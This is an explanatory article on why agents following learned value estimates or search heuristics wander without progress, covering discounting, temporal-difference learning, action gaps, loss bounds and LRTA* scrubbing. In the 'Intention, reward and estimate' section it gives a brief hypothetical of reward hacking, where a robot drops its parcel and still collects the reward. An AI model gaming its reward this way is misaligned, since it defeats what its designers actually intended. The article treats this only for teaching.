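# How learned value estimates and heuristics leave agents wandering without progress

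## Rewards, value estimates and what counts as progress

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate web browsers are all agents. Few agents can work out every consequence of every action in advance, so many give each situation they could move to a number that estimates how promising it is, then move to the one with the best number. This works as long as the numbers improve along the way to the goal. Where they are flat, out of date or wrong, the agent can keep acting forever without getting closer, even if its designers described the goal correctly.

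Most of the vocabulary for this failure comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the current state and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number, called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to find out by acting.

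### The corridor

A row of eleven cells is enough to define the terms. The cells are numbered by their distance from the goal, which is cell 0 at the right-hand end. Cell 10 is against the left-hand wall. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, but a move into the wall leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*. Every other move earns 0. Researchers call such a reward *sparse* because it is zero almost everywhere.

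The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's cell. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Always go right" is a policy, and in this corridor it is the best one.

A reward that arrives later usually counts for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent's total, or *return*, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the move after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell d to the goal earns its 1 on the d-th move, for a return of 0.9^(d−1). That comes to 1 from cell 1, 0.9 from cell 2, 0.81 from cell 3 and about 0.39 from cell 10. (Some authors discount the first move as well and write γ^d. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses both countings in different places. The ratio between neighbouring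 cells is the same either way.)

The *value* V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A star, as in V* or Q*, marks the values under the best policy. Unlike the immediate reward, value includes the rewards that come later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a lot of reward now, but on a low battery it may end the mission, while a trip to the charger earns little now and can bring in more overall. In the corridor, every move except the last earns 0, so the agent needs values to choose which way to go.

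A *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest value. From cell 5, a step right followed by the shortest route is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A step left followed by the shortest route is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the greedy agent goes right. (It would do so with moderately wrong numbers too, provided that their order survived.)

The discount factor can determine whether value estimates guide an agent to its goal. Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three ordinary cells. With γ = 0, only the move into the goal has any value, so the agent has no guidance anywhere else. With γ = 1, either direction from the middle cell is worth 1, because the agent can turn round later and still collect the full reward. These values are correct, but they give the agent no reason to head straight for the goal. With an intermediate γ, such as 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

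### How the agent learns its estimates

The numbers so far are true values. A learning agent has only a *value estimate*, its own running approximation, which in the simplest case starts at zero everywhere. The classic way to improve it is temporal-difference learning. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached. The bracketed term is the target minus the old estimate, and the agent adds a fraction η of this difference, called the step size, to the old estimate. Suppose η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent walks straight from cell 3 to the goal in three successive episodes.

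| | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In episode 1, no estimate changes until the last move. The target for that move is 1 and the old estimate is 0, so V(1) rises half way, to 0.5. In episode 2, the move from cell 2 to cell 1 earns no reward, but V(1) is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(2) rises half way, to 0.225. V(3) first rises above 0 in episode 3. When the agent updates after each move in this way, the effect of the reward spreads backwards by one cell per episode.

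*Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. It lets the agent learn from every move. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends and uses the return the agent actually collected. Murphy describes this as often much less efficient. But bootstrapping also spreads errors from one estimate to another. If the estimate for cell 1 were mistakenly 5, the next move from cell 2 would pull V(2) towards 4.5, even though no reward justified it. Q-learning, a widely used variant, applies the same kind of update to Q, with a target built from the highest estimate among the actions available in s′.

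### Heuristics and cues

Search algorithms, such as those that move characters around a video game map, use *heuristics*, which are closely related to value estimates. In *Learning in Real-Time Search*, Bulitko and Lee (2011) define the true cost h*(s) as the lowest total cost of travelling from state s to the nearest goal, and treat the heuristic h(s) as an approximation of it. On their game maps, a straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move √2, and the initial heuristic is the length the shortest path would have if the map had no walls. This estimate is exact on open ground but can be far too low when a wall stands between the agent and the goal. The agent looks a limited number of moves ahead and chooses its move by comparing the heuristic values of the states it could reach.

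Unlike values, costs are better when lower, but in the corridor the two carry the same information, since h* is d and V* is 0.9^(d−1). The same relation appears in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024), where a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere makes V* reflect the number of steps remaining. If the reward is instead −1 for every move, with no discounting, V* is exactly −h*. Agents can also learn heuristics. Bulitko and Lee study agents that revise h as they travel, partly to escape endless loops, and connect this with learning state values in reinforcement learning.

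A *cue* is a feature of the surroundings that predicted reward in the past and now attracts the agent. Temporal-difference learning can produce cues without anybody intending it. In the table above, the surprise moved from the arrival to the cells before it. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, on learning in humans, describes this backward shift as the way earlier signals acquire predictive value. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes the method with states that can represent cues and outcomes, so a state doesn't have to be a place. If a lamp hangs over cell 1, an agent that can see the lamp but not its own position will come to rate "lamp overhead" highly. If the lamp is moved to cell 8, the high rating moves with it. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* describes comparable behavior in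 some rats, which sniff and nibble a lever as if it were food when it signals that food is about to appear elsewhere.

### Measuring progress

To show that an agent is making no progress, an observer needs a measure that does not depend on the agent's own estimate. The *distance to goal* d(s) is the smallest number of steps that takes the agent from s to a goal. (*On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009) uses the same definition for moves of unequal cost, as a minimum over all goal states.) *Progress* over k steps is d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊ₖ). The agent is *wandering* over those k steps if it keeps acting but its progress is zero or negative.

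Because d counts steps along open routes, an agent walking around a wall makes progress even while its straight-line distance to the goal grows. The choice of k needs care. With k = 1, an agent pacing between cells 5 and 6 scores +1 whenever it moves right and −1 whenever it moves left, and any odd k has the same defect. An even k gives 0, as does averaging over many starting points.

Judging progress over very short windows would also class much competent behaviour as wandering. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) took 2,000 recorded stretches of human activity at each of several lengths and checked how many moved steadily closer to their end point. Of the four-step stretches, 51% did, compared with 0.1% of the eight-step stretches. Distance was measured between a model's internal representations of video, a much cruder measure than d, so some of the drop may reflect the measure rather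 than the people's behaviour, but either way one step in the wrong direction is poor evidence of wandering.

Researchers who cannot compute d measure something they can observe instead. Lee, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, studied simulated tasks in which an agent pushes a block to a target position, planning with a learned model of what its pushes will do. They counted an episode as stalled if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees between planning steps 20 and 30. In the four settings they compared in detail, at least 97% of the failures were stalls. During these stalls, the model predicted that every batch of actions would bring an improvement of 0.030 to 0.095 on its own cost scale, but the actual improvement was zero. With one planning method, the agent mostly idled. With another, which samples fresh plans, it never idled, yet in three of the settings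 the block still barely moved in 90 to 99% of the failures. A test for idleness would have missed these failures, which is a good reason to measure the block's movement rather than the agent's.

Tasks on the web have no map. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) divides each task into subgoals that a reviewer can verify, and defines progress at a step as the change in the share of subgoals verified as complete. With four subgoals, entering the right date might add 0.25, and overwriting it later would subtract 0.25. This scale is coarse, because an agent may need a dozen sound steps between subgoals, all of which score 0, so k has to be larger than in a corridor. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) instead has a language model grade each turn from 0 to 1 by how closely it repeats earlier failed attempts. This catches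 loops, but an agent that tried a different useless action every turn could still get a good grade.

Distance alone cannot separate wandering from exploration either. Suppose the agent starts in cell 5 and knows only that the goal is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor. It walks left to cell 10 and finds that the goal is not there. Its distance to the goal has doubled, so by the test above it has wandered for five steps. But the trip removed one bit of uncertainty, and the agent can now walk straight to the other end. A second trip to cell 10 would provide no new information. Whether a stretch without progress is useful exploration or wandering therefore depends on whether the agent gains information that bears on where to go next.

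*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) makes much the same distinction for language-model agents. It counts an action as exploratory if it tests or rules out a plausible branch, even if the attempt fails, and as noise if it continues, with no meaningful change of approach, down a branch the agent has already ruled out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which studies people and language models playing unfamiliar games, labels stretches of action as goal pursuit, information gathering or both. Because these labels rest partly on what the player said or the model wrote at the time, they are better evidence of purpose than of success. Whether an attempt yielded any information needs a separate check.

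### Intention, reward and estimate

Suppose now that the corridor belongs to a delivery robot. Its designer wants a parcel to reach the room at the right-hand end. The reward is 1 when the robot enters cell 0. The robot's estimate is the set of numbers it has learned so far. The designer's goal, the reward and the estimate can fail to match.

If the robot drops the parcel in cell 7 and rolls on to cell 0, it earns the full reward without doing what the designer wanted. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, arises from this gap between the designer's intention and the written reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the gap with two reward functions, one for the designer's true preferences and one for the proxy that the agent optimizes instead.

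Suppose instead that the robot holds on to its parcel, but its estimates have a false peak at cell 6. If it has stopped learning and acts greedily, it will go to cell 6, step off because it has to move, and step back, repeating this until the battery runs out. It earns 0, so it fails by both its designer's goal and the reward as written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems, puts such failures in a separate category, where the designer has specified the correct objective but the training data is insufficient or poorly curated, or the model is not expressive enough. Murphy likewise separates a misspecified reward from one that is correct but so sparse that the agent rarely gets any feedback.

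The written reward and the value estimate are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to states. People who compare two states may judge them partly by what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a learner that treats these judgements as pure reward and so learns a blend of reward and value. In the paper's worked example, even a slight blend can cause severe misalignment. In the corridor, standing in cell 1 earns no reward, and the cell has a value of 1 only because the next move can enter the goal.

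The reward record is often enough to tell the two robots apart, because the one that dumps its parcel collects 1 on every trip and the one that paces around cell 6 collects 0. From here on, we focus mainly on the pacing robot's problem, which is the gap between the reward as written and the agent's estimate of it.

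## When following a value estimate leads to the goal

The robot pacing around cell 6 is stuck because its estimates have a false peak. But learned estimates are almost always wrong somewhere, and many agents that follow them still reach their goals. Whether the errors matter depends mostly on whether they change how the agent ranks its options.

Suppose each action always has the same result, and an agent always takes the action it rates highest. The *ordering condition* holds if, in every state the agent meets, that action leads one step closer to the goal. An agent that starts d steps from the goal then reaches it in exactly d moves. The agent's value estimates can be inaccurate, as long as they lead it to rate a right action highest in each of these states.

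In the corridor, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If a greedy agent with fixed estimates turns left at any cell between itself and the goal, it can never get past that cell, because it compares the same estimates and turns left again every time it returns. On an open map, the condition is not necessary, since an agent can take a detour and still reach the goal.

A weaker condition allows for detours. If every state except the goal has a neighbour that the agent rates strictly higher, and the agent always moves to such a neighbour, it never visits a state twice. In a finite world it must therefore eventually stop, and it can only stop at the goal. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2016), in *Learning with Value-Ramp*, build on this idea with a learning algorithm whose estimates fall by a fixed amount for each step back from a reward. Whenever the agent visits a local maximum that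 has no reward, the update lowers that state's estimate. They prove that a greedy agent eventually stops walking in cycles without reward, provided that some action in each state reliably leads to a layer of states nearer the reward. The pacing robot had stopped learning, so its local maximum was never lowered.

In planning, lower estimates are better and some moves can make the goal unreachable. Dold and Helmert (2024) call planning heuristics that meet the equivalent condition *descending and dead-end avoiding*. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains*, study how complex such a heuristic must be if it is a sum of scores for features of the state. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key from the left end of a corridor before it can open a door at the right end. It should go left until it has the key, then right. Separate scores for position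 and for holding the key can't produce this, because the position scores would have to fall in both directions at once. The heuristic needs scores for combinations of position and whether the robot has the key.

### Order and accuracy

With γ = 0.9, cells 4 and 6 of the corridor have true values of about 0.73 and 0.59. An agent that puts them at 7,000 and −3 is wildly wrong about both and still steps right from cell 5. An agent that puts them at 0.65 and 0.66 is off by less than 0.08 on each, and steps left. (The order of the neighbours is enough only when both moves earn the same immediate reward. In cell 1, the agent compares the real reward of 1 with its estimate for cell 2, and an inflated estimate there could outweigh the reward.)

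Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, make a similar point about search programs that keep a list of the states they have reached and always continue from the one with the best score. They prove that such a program examines only states along one optimal path if and only if, at every stage, the state on that path scores strictly better than every other state on the list. They therefore train heuristics to rank states correctly rather than to predict the remaining cost, and this worked better on all eight problems they tried.

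One problem with predicting cost is that the training data usually consists of solved examples. A heuristic can be exact at every state along a known solution and still give a much too favourable estimate to a state just off it. In the corridor, an agent could have perfect estimates for cells 5 to 0 and still turn round in cell 5 because it had learned nothing about cell 6. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates this with two heuristics with zero training error. Greedy search finds a plan in linear time with the one trained on rankings, but not with the one trained on costs.

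An agent can reach the goal without accurate costs if it knows which way to go at each step, but accurate costs have other uses. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) compares them with the travel time in a navigation app, which drivers want to know even if they already have directions for every junction.

### How much error the order can survive

Suppose the agent's estimate for every action is within ε of the true value. At worst, the agent underrates the best action by ε and overrates the next best by ε, which narrows the difference between them by 2ε. It therefore still ranks the best action first as long as ε is less than half the *action gap*, the difference between the two actions' true values. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that once the error in a state is below this threshold, reducing it further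 does not improve the choice there.

In a longer corridor with γ = 0.99, going right from cell d is worth 0.99^(d−1) and going left is worth 0.99^(d+1). The action gap is

0.99^(d−1) × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.99^(d−1) × 0.0199.

| Distance to goal | Value of going right | Action gap | Largest safe error (just under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0199 | 0.00995 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.0074 | 0.0037 |
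| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.00013 | 0.000066 |

The gap is always about 2% of the value, so an agent whose errors were all below 1% of the true value would reach the goal from any distance. But noise in learned estimates tends to grow with distance, while the absolute size of the gap shrinks.

Farahmand uses the action gap to explain why agents often do well with poor value estimates. On a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, each tenfold drop in estimation error came with a roughly seventyfold drop in lost reward. Small gaps were rare on this chain, so the agent chose correctly in most states long before its estimates were accurate. Farahmand adds that where the gap is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little reward. This holds for a single choice, but an agent that goes the wrong way each time it returns to the same cell keeps adding small losses until it has lost the whole value of the goal.

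In *Increasing the Action Gap*, for example, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) gave an agent the task of balancing a simulated bicycle and riding it to a goal one kilometre away. A successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 time steps of a hundredth of a second each, so no single action matters much. The value table is also coarse, dividing the direction to the goal into 36-degree arcs, while one time step usually changes the angle by less than 0.2 degrees. With the standard update, the early greedy policies circled the goal forever.

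The standard update values a bad action as if the agent will act optimally straight afterwards, which makes the mistake look minor. Bellemare and colleagues changed only the case where an action leaves the agent in the same state. Their update then values the action as if the agent will repeat it. This lowers the values of bad actions but not the value of the best one, so the gap between them widens. Agents following the resulting policies soon rode to the goal.

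Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so there may be no distinct second-best action to compare with the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the argument to such cases by replacing the gap with the rate at which the true value drops as the action moves away from the best one. The steeper the drop, the less a given error in the estimates can shift the agent's choice.

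### From wrong estimates to lost reward

A well-known result puts a limit on how much reward a greedy agent can lose through its errors. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, suppose that the estimate of V* is off by at most ε in every state, and prove that the loss is at most

2γε / (1 − γ).

To see why, let L be the largest loss in any state, and consider a state where it occurs. The agent takes action b there although a is better, so it must have rated b at least as high as a. Each rating depends on estimates for the next states, which are off by at most ε and are multiplied by γ, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent loses at most L, which is also multiplied by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

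With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98. But the largest return in the corridor is 1, so no agent could lose more than 1 even if it never moved, and the bound is useless here. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes it as quite likely loose. Even so, errors of 0.01 can cost the agent everything. Suppose all its estimates are exact except for two:

- cell 1 has a true value of 1, and the agent's estimate is 0.99;
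- cell 3 has a true value of 0.9801, and the agent's estimate is 0.9901.

In cell 2 the agent compares these two numbers and steps left to cell 3. There it compares 0.99 for cell 2 with about 0.97 for cell 4, and steps right, back to cell 2. It moves back and forth between these cells forever and earns nothing, though no estimate is off by more than 0.01.

The bound guarantees arrival only if it is smaller than the value of reaching the goal. From cell 500, that value is 0.0066, so an agent that loses less than this must reach the goal. The bound falls below 0.0066 only if ε is below about 0.000034, roughly half the error that the action gap allows at that distance. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choices among a finite set of whole policies. If the best policy beats every worse one by at least Δ, and the loss is provably below Δ,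 then the chosen policy must be one of the best.

A small loss can also hide a complete failure. At distance 500, an agent that never reaches the goal loses only 0.0066 in discounted reward. Singh and Yee warn about this, and advise choosing the discount factor and the sizes of the rewards carefully when the only aim is reaching a goal. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives the same factor, 2γ/(1 − γ), for agents that take risk into account, so the problem is not limited to agents that maximize average reward.

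One test can show that an agent will reach a reward, even when the true values are unknown. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls a heuristic h *pessimistic* if every state s has an action for which h(s) ≤ r + γh(s′). Suppose the estimates pass this test everywhere in a finite, deterministic world, the starting state has a positive rating, and the agent always takes the action with the highest r + γh(s′). As long as the agent earns no reward, the next state's rating must be at least h(s)/γ, which is higher than h(s) when γ is below 1. The ratings therefore keep rising until the agent reaches a reward. In the example above, cell 3 fails the test because 0.9901 is more than 0.99 × 0.99.

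Huang and colleagues argue that overrating states does more harm than underrating them, and their simulated agents lost more from false positive rewards than from false negatives. The difference is less clear in the corridor, because an agent can't go around an underrated cell there. On an open map it usually can, while an overrated cell may attract it from every side.

### Exact values that tie

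An agent can wander even if its values are exactly right. With no discount (γ = 1) and no penalty for moving, every cell has a value of 1, as in Murphy's three-cell example, so all the actions tie and a greedy agent may take any of them. If it breaks ties by going left, it will walk to the wall and stay there forever.

A sensible designer could end up with these values. If the aim is to maximize the probability of ever reaching the goal, the correct choice is a reward of 1 at the goal, with no discount and no step cost.

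Positive dynamic programming, the theory of maximizing total undiscounted reward when no reward is negative, explains the failure. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023), from the same lecture notes, describes the two properties an optimal policy needs. A policy is *thrifty* if every action preserves the best return still available. It is *equalizing* if the discounted value still ahead of the agent shrinks to zero, so that in the long run no reward is left uncollected. With γ = 1, pacing back and forth is thrifty because the full reward of 1 remains available after every step, but it isn't equalizing because the value ahead stays at 1 forever. A greedy agent checks only whether each action is thrifty.

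Discounting fixes this by penalizing delay. Since no value in the corridor exceeds 1, the discounted value ahead after t steps is at most γ^t, which shrinks to zero under any policy. Every policy is therefore equalizing, and only thrift needs checking. Pacing is no longer thrifty, because each step to the left lowers the best return the agent can still achieve.

A cost for each step has a similar effect. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, developed the theory of stochastic shortest paths for problems where moves have uncertain results. In this theory, a *proper* policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) states the standard assumptions: a proper policy exists, and every improper policy has an infinite total cost from at least one state. Under these assumptions,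 an optimal policy exists and is proper. If moves are free, an agent can pace back and forth forever without adding any cost, so the second assumption fails. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) rules out such free cycles by requiring every step to cost at least some positive minimum.

In theory, the penalty for each step can be arbitrarily small. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) adds a small penalty to every step, and as that penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the best proper policy of the original problem. An agent with imperfect estimates needs a larger penalty. If each move has a penalty of c and the goal still gives a reward of 1, the undiscounted value of a cell d moves from the goal is 1 − cd, and the action gap is 2c at every distance. The agent will move towards the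 goal if its errors are below c. With c = 0.001, it can tolerate about fifteen times as much error at distance 500 as with a discount of 0.99, but only about a ninth as much at distance 10.

Sometimes the designer can't add a cost without changing the problem. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that when cycles can have zero or negative cost, an improper policy may be optimal and the standard algorithms may not converge to the right values. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) addresses goal problems in which an agent that acts greedily on the optimal values may never reach the goal. Its method alternates between searching and finding and removing the cycles that would trap the agent.

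### What unreliable guidance costs

Suppose now that the guidance is right some of the time. An agent starts against the wall of a corridor, 20 cells from the goal. From the wall it can only step right. Everywhere else, it steps right with probability p and left with probability q = 1 − p, and each step is independent of the others. This could describe an agent whose estimates have fresh noise at every visit, or one that breaks ties at random. (An agent with fixed errors is worse off, since it repeats the same mistake every time.)

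Let e(k) be the expected number of steps to get from cell k to cell k − 1 for the first time. The agent always takes one step. With probability q that step goes left, and the agent then needs e(k+1) steps to get back to cell k and another e(k) to get from there to cell k − 1. So

e(k) = 1 + q[e(k+1) + e(k)], which gives e(k) = [1 + q e(k+1)] / p.

At the wall, e(20) = 1. Working towards the goal from there and adding up all twenty terms gives the expected time to arrive.

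| Chance of a right step | e(20) | e(19) | e(18) | e(1) | Total for 20 cells | Total for 40 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5 | 88 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 39 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 8.5 | 13,296 | about 39,800 | about 133 million |

(If the agent could also waste moves by walking into the wall, as in the eleven-cell corridor, the totals for 20 cells would be about 90, 420 and 49,800.)

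At p = 0.6, the agent gains a fifth of a cell per step on average, so each cell soon takes about five steps and the total number of steps grows in proportion to the length. At p = 0.5, the agent has no guidance, and the total is the square of the length. At p = 0.4, each cell takes roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the one before, and the last cell accounts for a third of the total. The agent would then need far fewer steps if it ignored its guidance and chose each direction by coin toss.

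Dividing the journey into stages can greatly reduce the number of steps. Huang and colleagues prove that several short random walks can take less total time than one long one, by up to a factor of the number of stages. They apply this to learning from sparse rewards, where the updates to a neural network can amount to a random walk through its possible settings. In the 20-cell corridor at p = 0.5, four stages of five cells take 4 × 5² = 100 steps instead of 400. This assumes that a gate closes behind the agent after each stage; otherwise it can drift back to the start, and the total is still 400. With gates, even the agent that goes the right way only 40% of the time needs about 217 steps instead of 39,800.

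## Dead ends and flat regions in heuristics

Suppose a robot's goal is just behind a wall, and the robot estimates the remaining distance as if the wall were not there. The way around the wall begins with steps that increase the straight-line distance, so a greedy robot rates them worst. Because its estimate ranks steps in the wrong order near the wall, the robot stays there.

A *local minimum* of estimated cost is a state, such as the cell against the wall, that isn't the goal but has a lower estimate than all its neighbours. On a *plateau*, all the estimates are equal, so they give the agent no direction. For example, a warehouse robot guided by the number of undelivered parcels is on a plateau between deliveries, because the number stays the same wherever it drives. A *heuristic depression* is a larger trap. *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search* (Huntley and Bulitko,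 2013) quotes Ishida's definition of it as a connected set of states whose estimates are no higher than those of the surrounding states.

A one-cell-wide pocket in a wall is a simple depression. Cell A is at the closed end, two cells from the goal on the other side of the wall. Cells B, C and D lead from A to the exit, E. The estimates for A to E are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The agent starts in C, two moves from the exit. If the estimates are fixed, it moves to B and then to A, has to step back to B, and returns to A, repeating the last two moves forever.

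### Raising the estimates

Korf's Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), published in 1990, gets the agent out by changing the estimates as it moves. In the simplest version, every move costs 1 and the agent repeats three steps:

1. Look at the estimates for the neighbouring cells.
2. Raise the estimate for the present cell to one plus the lowest of these.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest estimate.

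If the agent breaks ties in favour of the exit, it leaves the pocket after 6 moves.

| Move | Agent in | Neighbours' estimates | New estimate for this cell | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B 3, D 5 | 4 (no change) | B |
| 2 | B | A 2, C 4 | 3 (no change) | A |
| 3 | A | B 3 | 4 (was 2) | B |
| 4 | B | A 4, C 4 | 5 (was 3) | C |
| 5 | C | B 5, D 5 | 6 (was 4) | D |
| 6 | D | C 6, E 6 | 7 (was 5) | E |

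The last three moves are all ties. If the agent breaks them towards the closed end instead, it visits A four times and needs 18 moves to reach E. An agent that ignored its estimates and moved to a random neighbouring cell each time would need 12 moves on average.

The agent does learn more from the slow run, which leaves A to D with estimates of 10, 9, 8 and 7. These equal the distance to the exit plus the exit's estimate of 6. The quick run leaves them at 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the agent later came back to C, it would choose B, at 5, over D, at 7, and walk into the pocket again.

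There is an exact relation between learning and travel here. A move from s to s′ changes the sum of all the estimates by 1 + h(s′) − h(s). When these changes are added up over a whole run, the h terms cancel except at the two ends, so

number of moves = total rise in the estimates + h(start) − h(end).

The agent walks longer when it has to correct its estimates more. The quick run raises the estimates by 8 in total, which gives a walk of length 8 + 4 − 6 = 6. The slow run raises them by 20, which gives a walk of length 20 + 4 − 6 = 18.

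If the estimates start no higher than the true costs, the update never raises one above its true cost, so the agent can't stay in the pocket forever. If it kept circling among the same cells, each visit to the cell with the lowest estimate would raise that estimate by at least 1, until some estimate exceeded the true cost. Korf's *Real-Time Heuristic Search* proves a similar guarantee for a related algorithm, Real-Time A*, which finds a solution to any solvable problem.

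LRTA* can take many moves even when it is guaranteed to reach the goal. In *Reaching the Goal in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Sturtevant and Bulitko cite a worst case of n²/2 − n/2 moves on a map with n states, or 4,950 moves on a map with 100 cells.

### Scrubbing

Researchers call this back-and-forth movement *scrubbing*. According to *Case-Based Subgoaling in Real-Time Heuristic Search for Video Game Pathfinding* (2014), it looks highly irrational to an observer and has kept LRTA* out of video games. It happens because the agent changes only one estimate per move, usually by a small amount, so correcting estimates that start far too low takes many visits.

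Tie-breaking greatly affects how many moves an agent needs. In Sturtevant and Bulitko's examples, an agent with lucky ties walks straight to the goal of a ten-cell corridor in 9 moves, while one with unlucky ties needs 20 moves in a 13-cell corridor. The number of moves grows in proportion to the corridor's length with lucky ties and to the square of its length with unlucky ones. The same is true of the pocket. An agent with unlucky ties takes n² moves to get out from the closed end of a pocket n moves deep, which is also the average for coin tossing.

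Open ground can make the wandering worse. Suppose the agent can't reach the goal until it has raised its estimate for one misleading cell by Δ. Neighbouring estimates can differ by at most 1, so the agent must also raise the estimates of surrounding cells. Sturtevant and Bulitko show that the estimate for a cell r steps away must rise by at least Δ − 2r. On a two-dimensional map, the sum of these rises grows with Δ³, while the number of affected cells grows only with Δ². Each move adds at most 2 to the sum, so the average number of visits per cell must grow as the map and its misleading region get larger. The proof assumes that ties between moves are broken unfavourably, but breaking them randomly helped little in a test on a map with a corner-shaped wall, where only 18% of runs needed less learning at the misleading cell than the theory predicted.

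Another experiment used 600 problems on maps from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*, all with shortest paths of length 400 to 404. The agent travelled a distance of roughly 400 + 2.7x^2.5, where x is the largest rise in any state's estimate. When it searched 100 states ahead before moving, the exponent was similar, at 2.65, but the factor fell from 2.7 to 0.03. For x = 100, the two formulas give distances of about 270,000 and 6,400. A later paper, *Scrubbing During Learning in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Sturtevant and Bulitko, 2016), reports that the proof does not extend to more complex algorithms, although its result still describes their practical performance fairly well.

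### Recognising a depression

Looking further ahead shortens the agent's path but takes more computation. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, measured this on 12 game maps with a version of LRTA* that updates every state it examines. When it examined one state per round of planning, the average path cost was about 1.15 million. With up to 512 states, the cost fell to about 7,300, but each round took around 200 times as long.

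Hernández and Baier wanted the agent to recognise depressions and avoid them. Ishida's definition was too narrow for this, because it leaves out the cost of getting to the edge. Suppose a cell three steps inside an exit has an estimate of 7 and the exit has an estimate of 6. The cell is rated worse than the exit, so by Ishida's definition they need not be in a depression together. But leaving through the exit costs at least 3 + 6 = 9, so 7 is too low. In their *cost-sensitive* definition, a region is a depression if every state s in it has

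h(s) < k(s, s′) + h(s′)

for every state s′ just outside, where k is the cheapest cost of getting from s to s′ through the region. On their example grids, an LRTA* agent visited every cell of such a depression two or three times before it escaped. Widening the grid made the walk longer and the cost-sensitive depression larger, but left Ishida's depression the same size.

An agent can detect these regions while it moves, because any state whose estimate has risen must have been in one. With the *mark-and-avoid* rule, the agent marks such states and prefers unmarked ones. With *move-to-border*, it chooses the state whose estimate has risen least, which helps when every state within view is already marked. In our pocket example, either rule gets the agent out in 6 moves however it breaks ties. When it steps back from A to B, the estimate for A has already risen and the estimate for C has not,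 so it goes to C. The agent still has to walk to the closed end once before it has any evidence of the depression.

In tests on game maps and mazes, move-to-border sometimes shortened the agent's path by a factor of ten, mostly when the agent had little time to look ahead. Both rules keep LRTA*'s guarantee of reaching the goal in a finite space where a solution exists.

Another approach is to remove the depressions before the agent sets out. Huntley and Bulitko describe an algorithm that divides the map into regions where greedy movement works, then stores chains of intermediate goals that link the regions. The agent follows the heuristic from one intermediate goal to the next without updating it. This method requires a map in advance, and the preparation takes time.

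### Breadth-first search and random walks

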